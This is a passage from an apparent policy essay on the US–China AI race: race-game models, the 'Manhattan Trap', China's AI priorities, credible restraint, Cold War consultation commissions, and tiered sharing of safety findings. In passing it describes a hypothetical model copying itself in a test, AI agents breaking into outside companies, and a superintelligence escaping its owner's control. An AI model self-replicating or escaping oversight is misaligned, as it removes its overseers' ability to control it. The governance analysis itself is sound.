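*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) extends this model to races that the better performer can lose. It adds a parameter called decisiveness (m), which sets how much a lead raises the chance of winning. A state whose score is 0.1 higher than its rival's wins about 65 per cent of the time at m = 6 and more than 99 per cent at m = 50. As m grows without limit, luck disappears and the results become those of Armstrong and colleagues.

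In an example with high enmity, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge when m is above 6, and safer when m is below 6. If luck may decide the race, a state gains less by cutting corners, and states that know they are closely matched reduce their corner-cutting the most. A state that knows it is far behind may also give up, whereas it would have gambled if it had been guessing its position. The disagreement between the two papers is therefore mostly about whether a small lead settles the race.

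The missile race of the late 1950s shows how secrecy can do damage. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately believed him. The United States built quickly, and by 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles while the Soviet Union had 4. Sputnik shows that accurate information can also speed up a race. The satellite showed Washington that its competitor was close, and the United States hurried its own into orbit within four months. Emery-Xu and colleagues use one case for each combination of open or secret race and close or distant competitor, so their history illustrates the model without really testing it.

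It is hard to say how decisive the AI race is. The race for the atomic bomb became more decisive as it went on. Physicists in several countries published openly on fission when estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from a pound to 44 tons, but American scientists began to hide their results as a bomb began to look achievable. The AI race may also be becoming more decisive. America's lead of some months does not yet seem very decisive, but AI agents that speed up AI research could make the next lead harder to close. If so, governments would do better to start exchanging information early, while luck can still affect who wins.

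In another version of the model, the loser also runs risky tests, which raises the danger because each state gets less of the benefit of its own caution. This version resembles AI development more closely than a race in which only the winner can cause a disaster, because many developers test and release powerful models.

### When rivals can watch and respond

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets a competitor slow down after seeing its rival slow down, which neither of the models above allows. Two firms can change speed at any moment, while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Whenever the more capable firm is ahead of safety research, both firms face a chance of a disaster that would end their profits for good. They can keep racing, or they can pause until safety research catches up, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing.

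If the risk of disaster is low, the firms cannot sustain pacing. If it is high, only pacing is stable. In between, both racing and pacing are stable, and which one the firms settle into depends on what they expect of each other. This middle range resembles the trust dilemma, and talks could do the most good there. Faster progress on safety also favours pacing, so joint safety research might change the firms' incentives as well as build trust.

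Secrecy makes pacing harder. If a firm can hide a new model for months before deploying it, it can build a larger lead before its rival reacts, so cheating becomes more tempting. So knowing about a rival's progress is useful for checking that the rival is keeping to a slower pace, but dangerous when a state uses it to decide how hard to race. Fudenberg and Koh modelled firms that maximise profits, though they think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

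Even a warning can make a race worse. A laboratory that publishes proof that its AI system is dangerous also hints at how advanced the system is. In the model in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026), the warning helps outsiders protect themselves, but a rival may conclude that it is falling behind and speed up, even though it fully believes the warning. The most advanced laboratories have the most to lose if rivals speed up, so they stay silent more often. Paying laboratories to report produces more warnings, but rivals speed up after a larger share of them. Still, if a laboratory's only reason to report is to prevent an accident that would hurt everyone, its warnings reduce the risk on balance.

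Some evidence suggests that developers react this quickly. Ding notes that OpenAI reported starting a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. Those were rumours of success, though, and nobody has shown that a safety warning had the same effect. In Ding's model, adding a narrower confidential channel sharply reduces how often each public warning sets off a chase. Such a channel would help a consultation body less, because the rival's government would be a member and would hear the warnings.

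### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma and that most people who favour racing have mistaken it for a prisoner's dilemma. They oppose a congressional commission's November 2024 recommendation that America start a crash programme like the one that built the atomic bomb. They grant the programme's supporters that the first state with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, even over countries with nuclear weapons, and that governments understand this and put survival above everything else. They then argue that if both premises are true, racing defeats its own purpose.

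They first argue that racing could lead to war. If one country's superintelligence would put a rival at its mercy, the rival has good reason to attack that country's data centres before the project is finished. The country is safe from attack only if the rival does not understand the stakes, cannot see the project, or thinks it may win. A rival that does not understand the stakes is not racing, so there is no need to race against it. The project would probably need too much electricity and too many chips to hide. A rival that thinks it may win must be very close behind, which leaves no time for safety work. Spying makes things worse, because the rival will keep up if it can steal the research and has more reason to attack if it cannot.

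A country that wins the race might also lose control of the system it built. A system that could defeat any army would threaten its owner too. It would give a decisive advantage only if its abilities grew very suddenly, since otherwise other countries would catch up, and sudden growth would also leave the least time to work out how to control it. Finally, whoever controlled the system inside the winning country could overpower that country's other institutions, so democracy in the United States might end even if the United States won.

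In Katzke and Futerman's illustrative payoffs, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state, mutual racing 1, racing alone 2, and holding back alone 0. With these numbers, restraint is the better choice if a state believes there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will also hold back. They therefore think verification could be far from perfect and still be good enough. But they did not estimate the payoffs, so the low threshold depends on the assumption that mutual restraint is far better than any other outcome.

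Another of their examples shows more clearly what talks might do. Suppose the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if America does not. If it considers those two outcomes equally bad, it will build. If talks cut the chance of China building it to 5 per cent, the United States would do better to wait.

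Several later papers agree with much of this. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) rejects the prisoner's dilemma partly because racing makes opponents more likely to race too. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war.

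The argument's premises are an obvious weakness. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, point out that a decisive advantage may be impossible, because the leader would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation to a level it could accept. A government that expects AI to bring steady gains instead of sudden dominance is not caught in the trap, and has weaker reasons to hold back. Katzke and Futerman accept this, and say that a country can seek a general lead in technology without racing to superintelligence. Most of what the American and Chinese governments do about AI today is arguably this ordinary kind of competition.

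*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) raises the different problem that players may race no matter how large the catastrophe is. A shared catastrophe hurts a state just as much if its rival causes it, so a state that is sure its rival will press ahead gains little by holding back. Making the danger sound worse does not change this. This objection is strong if trust is close to zero, but it is compatible with a trust dilemma, where racing is also stable once both sides expect it.

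People may also be less cautious than the theory assumes. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants often chose unsafe development even when their private risk was at its highest level, 0.9. Laboratory volunteers with no country at stake may not behave as governments would, but real leaders may also have temptations that volunteers do not. A leader who expects to hold concentrated power could see it as a gain, even though Katzke and Futerman count it as a loss for the nation.

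Their optimism about verification also looks less secure than it did in 2024. It depends on a superintelligence project being separate from the rest of the economy and easy to tell apart from civilian AI. But the most capable models are now commercial products that also write much of the code for their successors, so it is hard to say where such a project would begin.

### Is China racing?

American arguments for racing usually depend on a claim about China. In *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) says he often hears the argument that America should slow down but cannot unless China does, and that China won't. He adds that several AI experts long insisted China was not "AGI-pilled", meaning convinced that AGI is coming and matters more than anything else.

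Chinese policy in 2025 gave them good grounds. The government's AI Plus plan, published that August, aimed for the use of AI devices and agents to pass 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030, according to the news site KrASIA. In Geopolitechs' *A Davos Discussion on China's "AI+" Policy*, Professor Gong Ke says the plan never mentions AGI. He adds that Beijing understands AGI's importance but puts more weight on spreading AI through production and daily life.

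The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, from October 2025, reads the same plan differently. It describes frontier breakthroughs and adoption across the economy as two inseparable pillars, and notes that the plan ties frontier models to milestones as late as 2035. The two readings conflict less than they seem to, because a government can want the best models without using the word AGI or believing that the first country to reach it wins everything.

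In 2026 the evidence still suggested that adoption was the priority, at least for the Chinese government. VandeHei (2026), in *Inside China's mind on AI*, describes officials as focused on domestic use that they can monitor and steer. Brookings finds that Chinese companies compete mainly on efficiency, adoption and putting AI into physical products, though some leaders, including the founder of DeepSeek and the chief executive of Alibaba, talk about AGI. This focus is partly a matter of necessity. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China says in DigiChina's *Forum* on the latest five-year plan that American chip controls are pushing Beijing to get more out of the hardware it has. China's priorities might change if it obtained more chips or if adoption disappointed. The think tank MERICS doubts that adoption will necessarily make workers more productive.

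Chinese companies may already be shifting. The blogger jacquesthibs (2026) reports in *Trump on superintelligence* that by November the developer Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training". He thinks the companies now take AGI seriously but not yet superintelligence. The same month *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that AI could develop goals of its own in an "intelligence explosion" and threaten human survival. The China specialist Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet. The article may reflect only the journal's view, and it did not call for slowing down. But a government would have less to gain from racing alone if it believed the warning.

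On balance, the evidence suggests that China's government wants to keep up at the frontier but does not organise its policy around reaching AGI first. That gives Washington a reason to raise its estimate of p, but one tempted state is enough to start a race. Suppose China would get 3 by racing alone and the United States would get 5. The United States races whatever it expects China to do, and China, seeing this, races too, because it gets 2 if both race and 0 if it alone holds back. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 essay in the Cairo Review, calls the American idea of an arms race a self-fulfilling prophecy for much the same reason, and regards misperception without dialogue as the main danger.

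### Showing restraint credibly

A government that plans to race has good reason to promise that it won't. According to jacquesthibs, Trump said the day after the Shenzhen summit that he and Xi agreed to "do some joint guardrails". Such a statement is easy to make, so it proves little. Political scientists call it cheap talk, and look for signals that would hurt a government that did not mean them.

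A signal can be expensive without being convincing. Suppose a state would get 5 by racing alone, and spends 2 on safety research to prove its good intentions. It has spent the 2 whether it races or not, so racing still beats care by 1. Patell and Guest conclude that such sunk costs are poor signals, because an aggressive state would willingly bear them while it waited for its chance.

Suppose the state instead deposits something worth 2, which it forfeits if it is the first to race. Racing alone now brings only 3, which turns the prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a foreign jurisdiction and use them remotely, so that the host could seize or destroy them if Washington broke its word. They admit that this is far outside what American policymakers would consider today. A public promise can work similarly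 if breaking it would ruin a government's reputation, but voters may not punish a leader for cheating a foreign rival, especially if their country gains from it.

Patell and Guest are most concerned with a promise by the United States never to use powerful AI to threaten another country's survival, even if it could. Such a promise might also weaken the urge to race. In the example, a careful state that faces a racer gets 0. If it could trust the winner to leave it alone, that outcome might be worth 1. Care would then be the better choice once the state was more than half sure that its rival would also be careful, instead of more than two-thirds sure.

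Such commitments can fail because powerful AI might change what they are worth. A deposit of 2 deters a state that could gain 5, but not one that could gain 50. Whoever succeeds Trump and Xi may also have different intentions.

A state could try to make an attack impossible, for instance by building only AI systems that refuse to help with one. But developers cannot yet make models refuse reliably. Other countries would also have to be convinced that the known systems were harmless and that no secret ones existed.

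The United States could also take more modest measures, such as appointing officials with a record of restraint, writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how its models should behave, or requiring the president to consult Congress before a first strike. Patell and Guest think each would probably be too weak alone, but several together might be enough. A real adversary would not be certain that a decisive advantage was possible, or that Washington wanted to use one, so it would not need complete reassurance.

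They regard diplomacy as a complement to these measures. It gives governments a place to negotiate deposits and inspections, and a way to find out whether the other side believes their commitments. It also gives each side fresh evidence of what the other intends. That evidence soon goes out of date because intentions can change, and governments that meet only a few times a year have few chances to update it.

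## The argument for a standing body, premise by premise

The need for fresh evidence about a rival's intentions is only part of the case for a standing consultation body. The full case has five premises:

1. Serious risks from AGI cross borders.
2. Competition makes states regulate AI less than they would if they decided together.
3. Part of that competition rests on beliefs about rivals and on missing assurances, and talks can change both.
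4. Talks work better when they are permanent than when governments call them in an emergency.
5. The United States and China cannot do the job alone.

If all five premises are true, governments have good reason to set up a permanent body that includes both rivals and requires its members to consult one another. The argument depends most on the fourth premise, because someone who accepts the first three could still be content with summits and a telephone line, and the fifth only affects who the members are.

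### Risks that cross borders

In May 2017, WannaCry, a program that locked people's files and demanded a ransom, infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the London policy institute Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) expect AI crises to spread as easily. For example, if several large AI providers failed at once, banks, hospitals and food distributors in many countries could fail with them.

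A sceptic could reply that WannaCry did much of its damage because many organisations, including parts of Britain's National Health Service, had not installed a fix that Microsoft had released two months earlier. A government can correct that kind of neglect without consulting other states. Other harms from AI, such as lost jobs, are also mainly matters for national governments.

But the premise requires only that some serious risks cross borders. Every country could use Microsoft's fix because the company had published it. If Country A does not disclose that its model copied itself in a test, nobody abroad can prepare. The sceptic's point does limit the agenda, since a consultation body would have little to offer on unemployment.

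### Rules weaker than states would jointly choose

Most states are wary of regulating AI too aggressively because they fear driving innovation elsewhere, according to Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance*. Wilkinson and colleagues note that France and Germany cited competitiveness when they lobbied to weaken the European Union's rules for general-purpose models, and that Britain's government promised to regulate AI and then concentrated on attracting American investment. The race models predict a similar reluctance, because a competitor that cuts corners bears only part of the risk.

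However, rules may be weak for reasons other than foreign competition. A government may sincerely believe that light regulation is best, or its own companies may have persuaded it. The digital industry's spending on lobbying in Brussels rose by more than half in the four years to 2025. Washington could already regulate its own companies but currently prefers not to, and an agreement with Beijing would not change that preference.

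Companies often argue that strict rules would give the market to foreign competitors, and this argument is much weaker if those competitors accept the same rules. Nobody has measured how much of the shortfall in regulation comes from competition. The premise is probably true, but a joint rule would remove only one reason for not regulating.

### Beliefs that talks can change

Talks can reassure a state that races only out of fear, but Wilkinson and colleagues think the obstacles to agreement are mostly real conflicts of interest. In their view, China cannot accept inspectors who would see the inner workings of its models, and the United States does not want to constrain its industry. They conclude that better-designed summits will not overcome these obstacles. But they also list disagreement over basic facts as an obstacle, and talks can help reduce that disagreement.

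Nuclear arms control gives some idea of how much rival states can learn about each other through regular exchanges. Under New START, the 2010 treaty that limited American and Russian strategic weapons, the two countries regularly exchanged data about their forces. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* quotes Rose Gottemoeller, the lead American negotiator, as saying that both had grown accustomed to having their deployments "laid bare to the other side". A government with that information has less need to plan for the worst case.

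The talks may not have changed anyone's mind. Podvig and Woolf (2019) note in *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control* that most experts think relations between Washington and Moscow improved before the big treaties of 1987 and 1991. On this view, the treaties resulted from the improvement and did not cause it. This supports a modest version of the premise, that talks help governments already willing to revise their beliefs and do much less for others.

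### The case for waiting for a crisis

Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that Washington and Beijing need to talk regularly before anything goes wrong. Officials who already know each other's procedures lose less time in an emergency. But getting governments to start is difficult. Wilkinson and colleagues believe that rapid progress may become possible only when a crisis makes inaction too damaging.

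"A Standing International Consultation Body for AGI" argues that in normal times, the states and companies able to block an agreement have good reasons to do so. A visible disaster concentrates authority in a few hands, makes vetoes harder to defend, and justifies measures that seemed extreme a month before. The opportunity is brief, because attention moves on and old interests regain their influence. Leaders in a hurry mostly use whatever institutions and draft agreements they already have.

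The evidence comes from documents and expert interviews about three crises, which Wilkinson and colleagues chose because governments responded to them so differently.

The financial crisis of 2007–08 erased more than $2 trillion in asset value, and all the major economies had failing banks at once. Officials understood how panic spread between banks, and central banks and finance ministries already had the staff and much of the authority to act. Afterwards the G20 became the main forum for economic cooperation, governments replaced the Financial Stability Forum with a stronger Financial Stability Board, and the Basel III rules required banks to hold more capital. Poorer countries had little say in any of this, though the crisis had hurt them too.

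WannaCry led to reform in Britain but not much internationally. Britain's new National Cyber Security Centre had enough technical credibility to coordinate the response, often through informal contacts with companies. The government later centralised its handling of such attacks. No international institution had jurisdiction or a prepared procedure, though the attack still helped states agree that hospitals should not be attacked.

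COVID-19 was by far the worst of the three, with more than 7 million officially recorded deaths and an estimated 19 to 36 million excess deaths, but it produced almost no lasting international institutions or procedures. Governments blamed each other for the pandemic, competed for vaccines and often distrusted the experts. The World Health Organization (WHO) could not make them cooperate.

Wilkinson and colleagues infer that a crisis is most likely to produce lasting cooperation when it hurts all the major powers alike, has a clear cause, and occurs in a field with trusted experts and existing institutions. They base this on three cases, which are too few to show which of these conditions matters most.

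#### Build now or wait?

The paper asks governments to prepare now by drafting agreements, giving AI safety institutes formal roles in a crisis, and setting up private diplomatic channels and networks of experts. One precedent for drafting early is the 2016 Kigali Amendment, which phases down a family of refrigerant gases. An American-led draft had existed for years before enough governments wanted it.

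History mostly favours building institutions early. The Financial Stability Board had a predecessor, and after Chernobyl the International Atomic Energy Agency gave diplomats somewhere to negotiate, which helps explain how states adopted a notification convention within five months. But COVID is a bigger problem for the fourth premise than Wilkinson and colleagues acknowledge. They describe the pandemic as a case without institutional foundations, yet the WHO was a permanent organisation with almost every state as a member and an established emergency procedure. It lacked power, and some governments did not trust it. A consultation body for AI would also lack enforcement power, so it could fail in the same way.

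An AI crisis might well resemble the pandemic more than the banking crash. If it began in one country's laboratory, that country would have reason to hide the cause, and its rival would have reason to exaggerate the blame. According to the paper, governments learn least from this sort of crisis, so waiting for one is a poor plan. The first serious crisis could also do damage that no later agreement would repair.

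The argument about political will is harder to answer. In the months after AI agents broke into outside companies in 2026, Washington and Beijing agreed on an alert channel but published no agreement requiring them to discuss anything. Governments probably won't accept a strong duty to consult for now, but they could still found a modest body with permanent staff and regular meetings, and keep a draft of the stronger duty ready for when leaders want it. Wilkinson and colleagues warn that large open dialogues are too slow for emergencies, but think they help establish a common vocabulary beforehand.

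### Is it only talk?

A body that cannot enforce anything may meet without achieving anything. The United States and the Soviet Union ran several such bodies for decades, so we can check this concern against their record.

The oldest was the Standing Consultative Commission, which the two governments set up in December 1972. It dealt mainly with the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited defences against missiles, and with a companion agreement on offensive weapons. Each side appointed a commissioner, a deputy, secretaries and advisers. They met in Geneva to discuss possible violations, ambiguous activities and changes in the strategic situation, and they exchanged messages between sessions. Their sixteenth session began in August 1979.

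The Standing Consultative Commission settled many practical matters. In 1974 it wrote procedures for dismantling surplus weapons, and in 1976 it wrote procedures for replacing missile defences. It found ways to speed up the urgent messages that the two governments had promised to send to reduce the risk of nuclear war. It also reached an understanding on which sites counted as test ranges. The American-Chinese alert channel, by contrast, still has no published definition of an incident.

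In secret testimony, later declassified in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979), two American commissioners described how the commission handled disputes. The United States had raised eight questions about Soviet compliance, including whether the Soviets had tested an air-defence radar for use against missiles. The Soviets had also raised complaints, including one about shelters that the Americans had put over their missile silos, which Sidney Graybeal, a former commissioner, thought was legitimate. Graybeal judged the commission effective at resolving such questions, though he was not a neutral witness because he had run the American side of it.

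Both men said privacy helped the commission work. Its rules barred either side from publishing the proceedings without the other's consent, although Graybeal said this did not give the Soviets a veto over the American government. Officials could ask about a suspicious activity without revealing how their intelligence services had found out about it, and without outsiders immediately concluding that the other side had cheated.

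#### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

The commission did much worse with its most famous case. The ABM Treaty required large early-warning radars to be on the edge of a country's territory and face outward, so that they could not guide a nationwide missile defence. In the early 1980s the United States saw the Soviets building one near Krasnoyarsk, in the middle of Siberia. American officials raised it in the commission in 1983. The Soviets said the radar was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty allowed.

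By then the commission had lost much of its standing in Washington. According to Everard's *Arms Control Discourse*, it had been particularly active under President Jimmy Carter, but the Reagan administration played it down throughout Reagan's first term. After meeting the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev in October 1986, Reagan complained that extensive exchanges had not corrected Soviet violations, according to the State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 260*.

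The treaty's five-yearly review in 1988 went no better. According to a note in the State Department's records, the Soviet negotiator Viktor Karpov conceded that the radar was in the wrong place and suggested that Moscow might have to destroy it. But *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1981–1988, Volume XLIV, Part 1* shows that the American delegation had orders to state its position on the main disputes and "refrain from entering into negotiations". At the end of August the US government (1988) announced that it had been urging the Soviets to correct the violation for more than five years. The USSR delegation (1988) replied the next day that the radar was for tracking space objects.

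In September 1989, after six years of talks had failed to settle the matter, Gorbachev wrote to President George H. W. Bush agreeing to dismantle the radar. He agreed out of political interest. He wanted disarmament, and American officials had reportedly told the Soviets that the Senate was unlikely to approve the next arms treaty, START, while the radar stood.

The talks still helped both sides understand the same facts, because Soviet officials had to admit in the commission that the radar would be poor at tracking objects in space. Podvig and Woolf compare this with a later dispute over a Russian cruise missile. The United States raised the dispute in 2013, but the commission responsible did not formally meet until late 2016. The United States never gave Russia its full evidence, the two never agreed on the facts, and the treaty ended in 2019. Podvig and Woolf think going around the commission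 made a settlement harder. Russia also had doubts about the treaty, however, so it might have collapsed anyway.

When both governments want a solution, such a body can be almost too accommodating. START barred Russia from putting more warheads on an existing type of missile. In 2007 Russia tested a multiple-warhead missile that was otherwise practically identical to its single-warhead one, and declared it a new type. The START commission agreed to distinguish the two missiles by a red box on the new one's container. Gottemoeller later said that no START dispute had ever become an alleged violation (The Moscow Times, 2010), though in this case that was apparently because Washington had chosen not to allege one.

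#### How the New START commission ended

New START had its own commission, the Bilateral Consultative Commission, which had to meet at least twice a year. The United States and Russia agreed to halt inspections and the commission's meetings during the COVID pandemic, according to NTI, an American organisation that works on nuclear risks. The United States tried to restart them in the second half of 2022, but Russia refused. In February 2023 Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty, citing American support for Ukraine.

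The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Russia* (2026) also blames the unsatisfactory way the two sides had carried out parts of the treaty. The commission existed to discuss those problems. Once the meetings had stopped for a reason nobody disputed, one government could keep them from resuming by staying away.

The New START treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Trump said he wanted a new treaty and called the old one "grossly violated", according to Bloomberg Government's *Nuclear Treaty's End Jolts Arms Control Debate* (2026). Within hours the Pentagon announced that the United States and Russia would restore a high-level military dialogue they had suspended in 2021 (The Moscow Times, 2026). The announcement followed progress in peace talks on Ukraine. Sceptics see this sequence as typical. *Lamentations for the New START Treaty are immaterial*, from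 the Oslo peace research institute PRIO, argues that a treaty is only as strong as the political will to observe it.

#### Yearly meetings between navies

The Incidents at Sea Agreement held up better when relations were bad. The United States and the Soviet Union signed it in May 1972, a day before the ABM Treaty, because their ships and aircraft kept harassing each other and sometimes collided. It set rules for manoeuvring at close quarters, had each navy report incidents through the other's naval attaché, and required a review every year.

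The reviews continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, when the two governments broke off much of their other contact. In 1985 John Lehman, the US Navy Secretary, said incidents had become much rarer than in the 1960s and early 1970s. The agreement could not prevent deliberate confrontations. In February 1988 two Soviet warships bumped two American ones in the Black Sea, where the governments disagreed about the right of passage.

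The navies had an easier subject than the arms control commissions. Neither navy wanted accidental collisions, the agreement did not limit the size of either fleet, and the talks were between officers who understood each other's work. The navies' talks are the best argument for permanence among these cases, and they also suggest that permanent talks last longest on narrow, professional questions.

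### How far the comparison with AGI goes

Like these Cold War delegations, the members of an AGI body would distrust each other, guard military secrets, and have to interpret ambiguous evidence. Specialists who test AI models might get along as the naval officers did, since no laboratory wants to lose control of its own system.

But the Standing Consultative Commission had treaties to interpret, so an official could ask whether a radar complied with a particular clause. Washington and Beijing have agreed on no comparable limits for AI, so their officials would first have to decide what counts as a problem. The superpowers could also check much for themselves. Satellites could show a radar under construction, and both navies were present at most of the incidents they discussed. A satellite image can reveal a data centre, but not that a model inside has learned to copy itself. Governments also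 owned the missiles and the ships, while companies own most of the leading AI models and may know things that their own governments do not.

The most worrying difference is how little time the body would have. The Krasnoyarsk dispute could run for six years partly because the radar had little military value. Country A's company wants to release its model about two months after the discovery. A body that worked at the pace of the 1980s would still be debating definitions when the model was released.

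The fourth premise therefore holds in a limited form. Permanent talks between rivals have settled technical questions, kept the facts clear and sometimes outlasted a political freeze. But they have not made a government give up something it wanted to keep, and governments could leave if they wanted to.

### What practitioners expect of informal talks

There is also a little evidence about AI itself. *Mitigating Catastrophic AI-Risks*, a 2026 student research project by Ebner, Jamal and colleagues at the Geneva Graduate Institute, studied informal diplomacy, meaning flexible talks that include companies, academics and campaign groups as well as officials. The project used a literature review, an expert survey and expert interviews to look for the conditions that allow cooperation, the forms it could take and the likely results. Latin America was the main regional case, with the African Union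 as a comparison.

The general survey had 17 respondents, including diplomats, technical experts, policymakers, academics and company staff. Of these, 82 per cent rated their worry about catastrophic AI risk at 6 or more on a scale from 1 to 10. Respondents gave their own regions an average of 5.41 out of 10 for the capacity to govern AI risks in advance. They rated academics and researchers the most trustworthy and cooperative group, at 3.67 out of 5, and private companies the least, at 2.54.

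Two-thirds of the answers about barriers to cooperation mentioned conflicting interests, especially between companies and governments. Respondents thought political buy-in was the most important feature of any coordination mechanism, which fits the history of the nuclear commissions. They considered incident reporting, a shared classification of risks and help with building expertise the most feasible areas for cooperation. They thought sharing computing power or details of advanced models was the least feasible.

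Latin American respondents had low expectations of informal diplomacy, with 44 per cent rating its effectiveness at 1 or 2 out of 5. One interviewee, however, found the dialogues useful for correcting details of regulation. The regional percentages are consistent with a group of only nine people, in which case one changed answer would move a result by 11 points.

Ebner and colleagues acknowledge that many respondents skipped the open questions, that African experts were hard to reach and that men were overrepresented. They did not try to establish cause and effect, so the study offers a hint about what seems achievable but cannot show whether talks work. Respondents most often chose public transparency as the way to build trust, whereas the American commissioners credited secrecy. Graybeal suggested a compromise in 1979, which was to keep discussions private while they lasted and then consider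 publishing the results.

### Why two powers might not be enough

The fifth premise is the least secure. The Standing Consultative Commission had only two governments as members and settled practical matters in private, and the naval reviews also had only two members. The United States and China dominate AI today. More members would mean more leaks and more interests to satisfy. If the aim is to slow the race between those two countries, a private channel between them may be better than a larger body.

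A two-member body is harder to defend when a crisis spreads to other countries. Countries excluded from the talks also tend to have rules imposed on them, as poorer states found after 2008. And which powers are important can change. The Standing Consultative Commission had two members until the Soviet Union broke up and left its weapons in several new countries. When the commission finished its 52nd session in June 1996, Belarus, Kazakhstan, Russia, Ukraine and the United States were still negotiating how to run it together, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Standing Consultative Commission Session Ends* (1996). If a third country's companies reach the frontier of AI, a two-member body would face the same delay. The two powers could keep a private channel inside a larger body if the other members accepted hearing some things late.

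## Sharing information between rivals

How soon a member would be told something, and how much, depends on the kind of information. A government risks little by telling its rival about a new way to keep models under control, but it would be reckless to explain how to break the encryption that protects its own banks. "Information sharing" covers at least six kinds of information, and companies hold most of them.

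### What the members could share

Safety research is the easiest information for rivals to share. It includes work on alignment (getting a model to pursue the aims its developers intend) and control (limiting the damage if it doesn't). Sharing it would make other states' models safer. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) made the most direct proposal, urging both governments before their September talks to commit to publishing their latest alignment and control research. Companies do much of this research, and sharing it is mainly a commercial risk for them, because a model that reliably does what people ask also sells better. Training models on human feedback, for example, began largely as safety research and helped turn language models into popular products.

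Evaluation methods are tests of what a model can do and how it behaves. If all members use the same test for self-copying, they can compare results across countries. Companies and government testing institutes both hold these methods. Sharing them is risky because a developer who knows the questions can train a model to pass, and a malicious reader can use a detailed test for help with biological weapons to learn which abilities to look for. Even so, methods are safer to share than results, and Washington and Beijing have already discussed exchanging methods.

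Country A's neighbours would most want evaluation results, since these show whether a danger exists now, but they also show how advanced a model is. For an unreleased model, often only the developer has the results, and a bad one could hurt the developer's sales or become evidence in court. The Center for American Progress notes that state attorneys general opened investigations into OpenAI after its agents broke into Hugging Face. A company lawyer who had followed those investigations would hesitate to send a list of failed tests to a foreign body.

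If a state gave notice of a large training run, the long computation that produces a new model, other states would have time to prepare their tests before the model exists. The developer and the data centre's owner would have to supply the information. Rivals would also learn how fast the country was moving and perhaps which building to sabotage, and a government that discovers it is behind may speed up. Members could reduce these risks by giving only the run's rough size and a three-month window for it.

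Software vulnerabilities are flaws that let intruders into a system. Other states can repair a flaw once they know about it, but a full description also helps attackers until a repair exists. Intelligence agencies may want to keep a flaw secret to use it themselves. AI companies now find many flaws, so a government may first hear of one from a company it doesn't control.

Planned regulation is the only one of the six that governments mostly hold themselves. Sharing early drafts would let other members object or prepare matching rules, but it would also give lobbyists and rivals an early look. The American government keeps even some of its existing rules secret. According to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows,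 and the administration has rejected or pulled back several. Members of Congress have demanded that the administration publish its framework for such reviews, and some groups have sued. Officials who resist those demands are unlikely to share drafts with Beijing.

A duty to consult would bind states, so each state would need a way to get the information from its companies. Without a law that requires disclosure, an American official could truthfully tell the other members that the government did not know.

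### How a sensitive finding would travel

Suppose Country A's company writes up the test in which its model copied itself and gives the full account to Country A's testing institute, whose staff repeat the test. Security officials then decide what information may leave the country. They send a description to the body's secretariat, where a few specialists from the member states read it and ask Country A questions. The secretariat sends a shorter version to every member government, and those governments tell their own cloud companies what a stray copy would look like. Once the companies have had time to protect their servers, the body publishes a summary.

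Different people would need different amounts of detail. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that any workable scheme must include tiered access, controlled ways of sharing, or delayed release, because the same technical information can serve attack and defence. For Country A's finding, the tiers might look like this:

| Who has access | What they would see |
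|---|---|
| The public | A model copied itself in a test; general advice on guarding servers |
| All member governments | How serious the finding is, how to recognise a copy, and the planned release date |
| A few cleared specialists from each member | The test and its full results, which they read on the body's premises |
| The company and Country A's government | The model's weights and the way the company trained it |

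The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has them can run the model, so no sensible scheme would involve sending them abroad.

The finding is most likely to get stuck with Country A's security officials, who can always say that release would be dangerous. The duty to consult matters most here, because it would oblige them to pass on at least what the table lists for all member governments. Country A will also leave things out if its main rival has a seat in the specialist group, but excluding the rival would limit the group to allies and give the rival less reason to contribute. The members could let a state read other members' test results only if it supplies its own.

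Every handover takes time, and a security review alone could use up most of the weeks left before the planned release.

### What outsiders can confirm

The specialists would still have to decide whether to believe Country A. They could confirm some claims without seeing the weights or learning how the company built the model.

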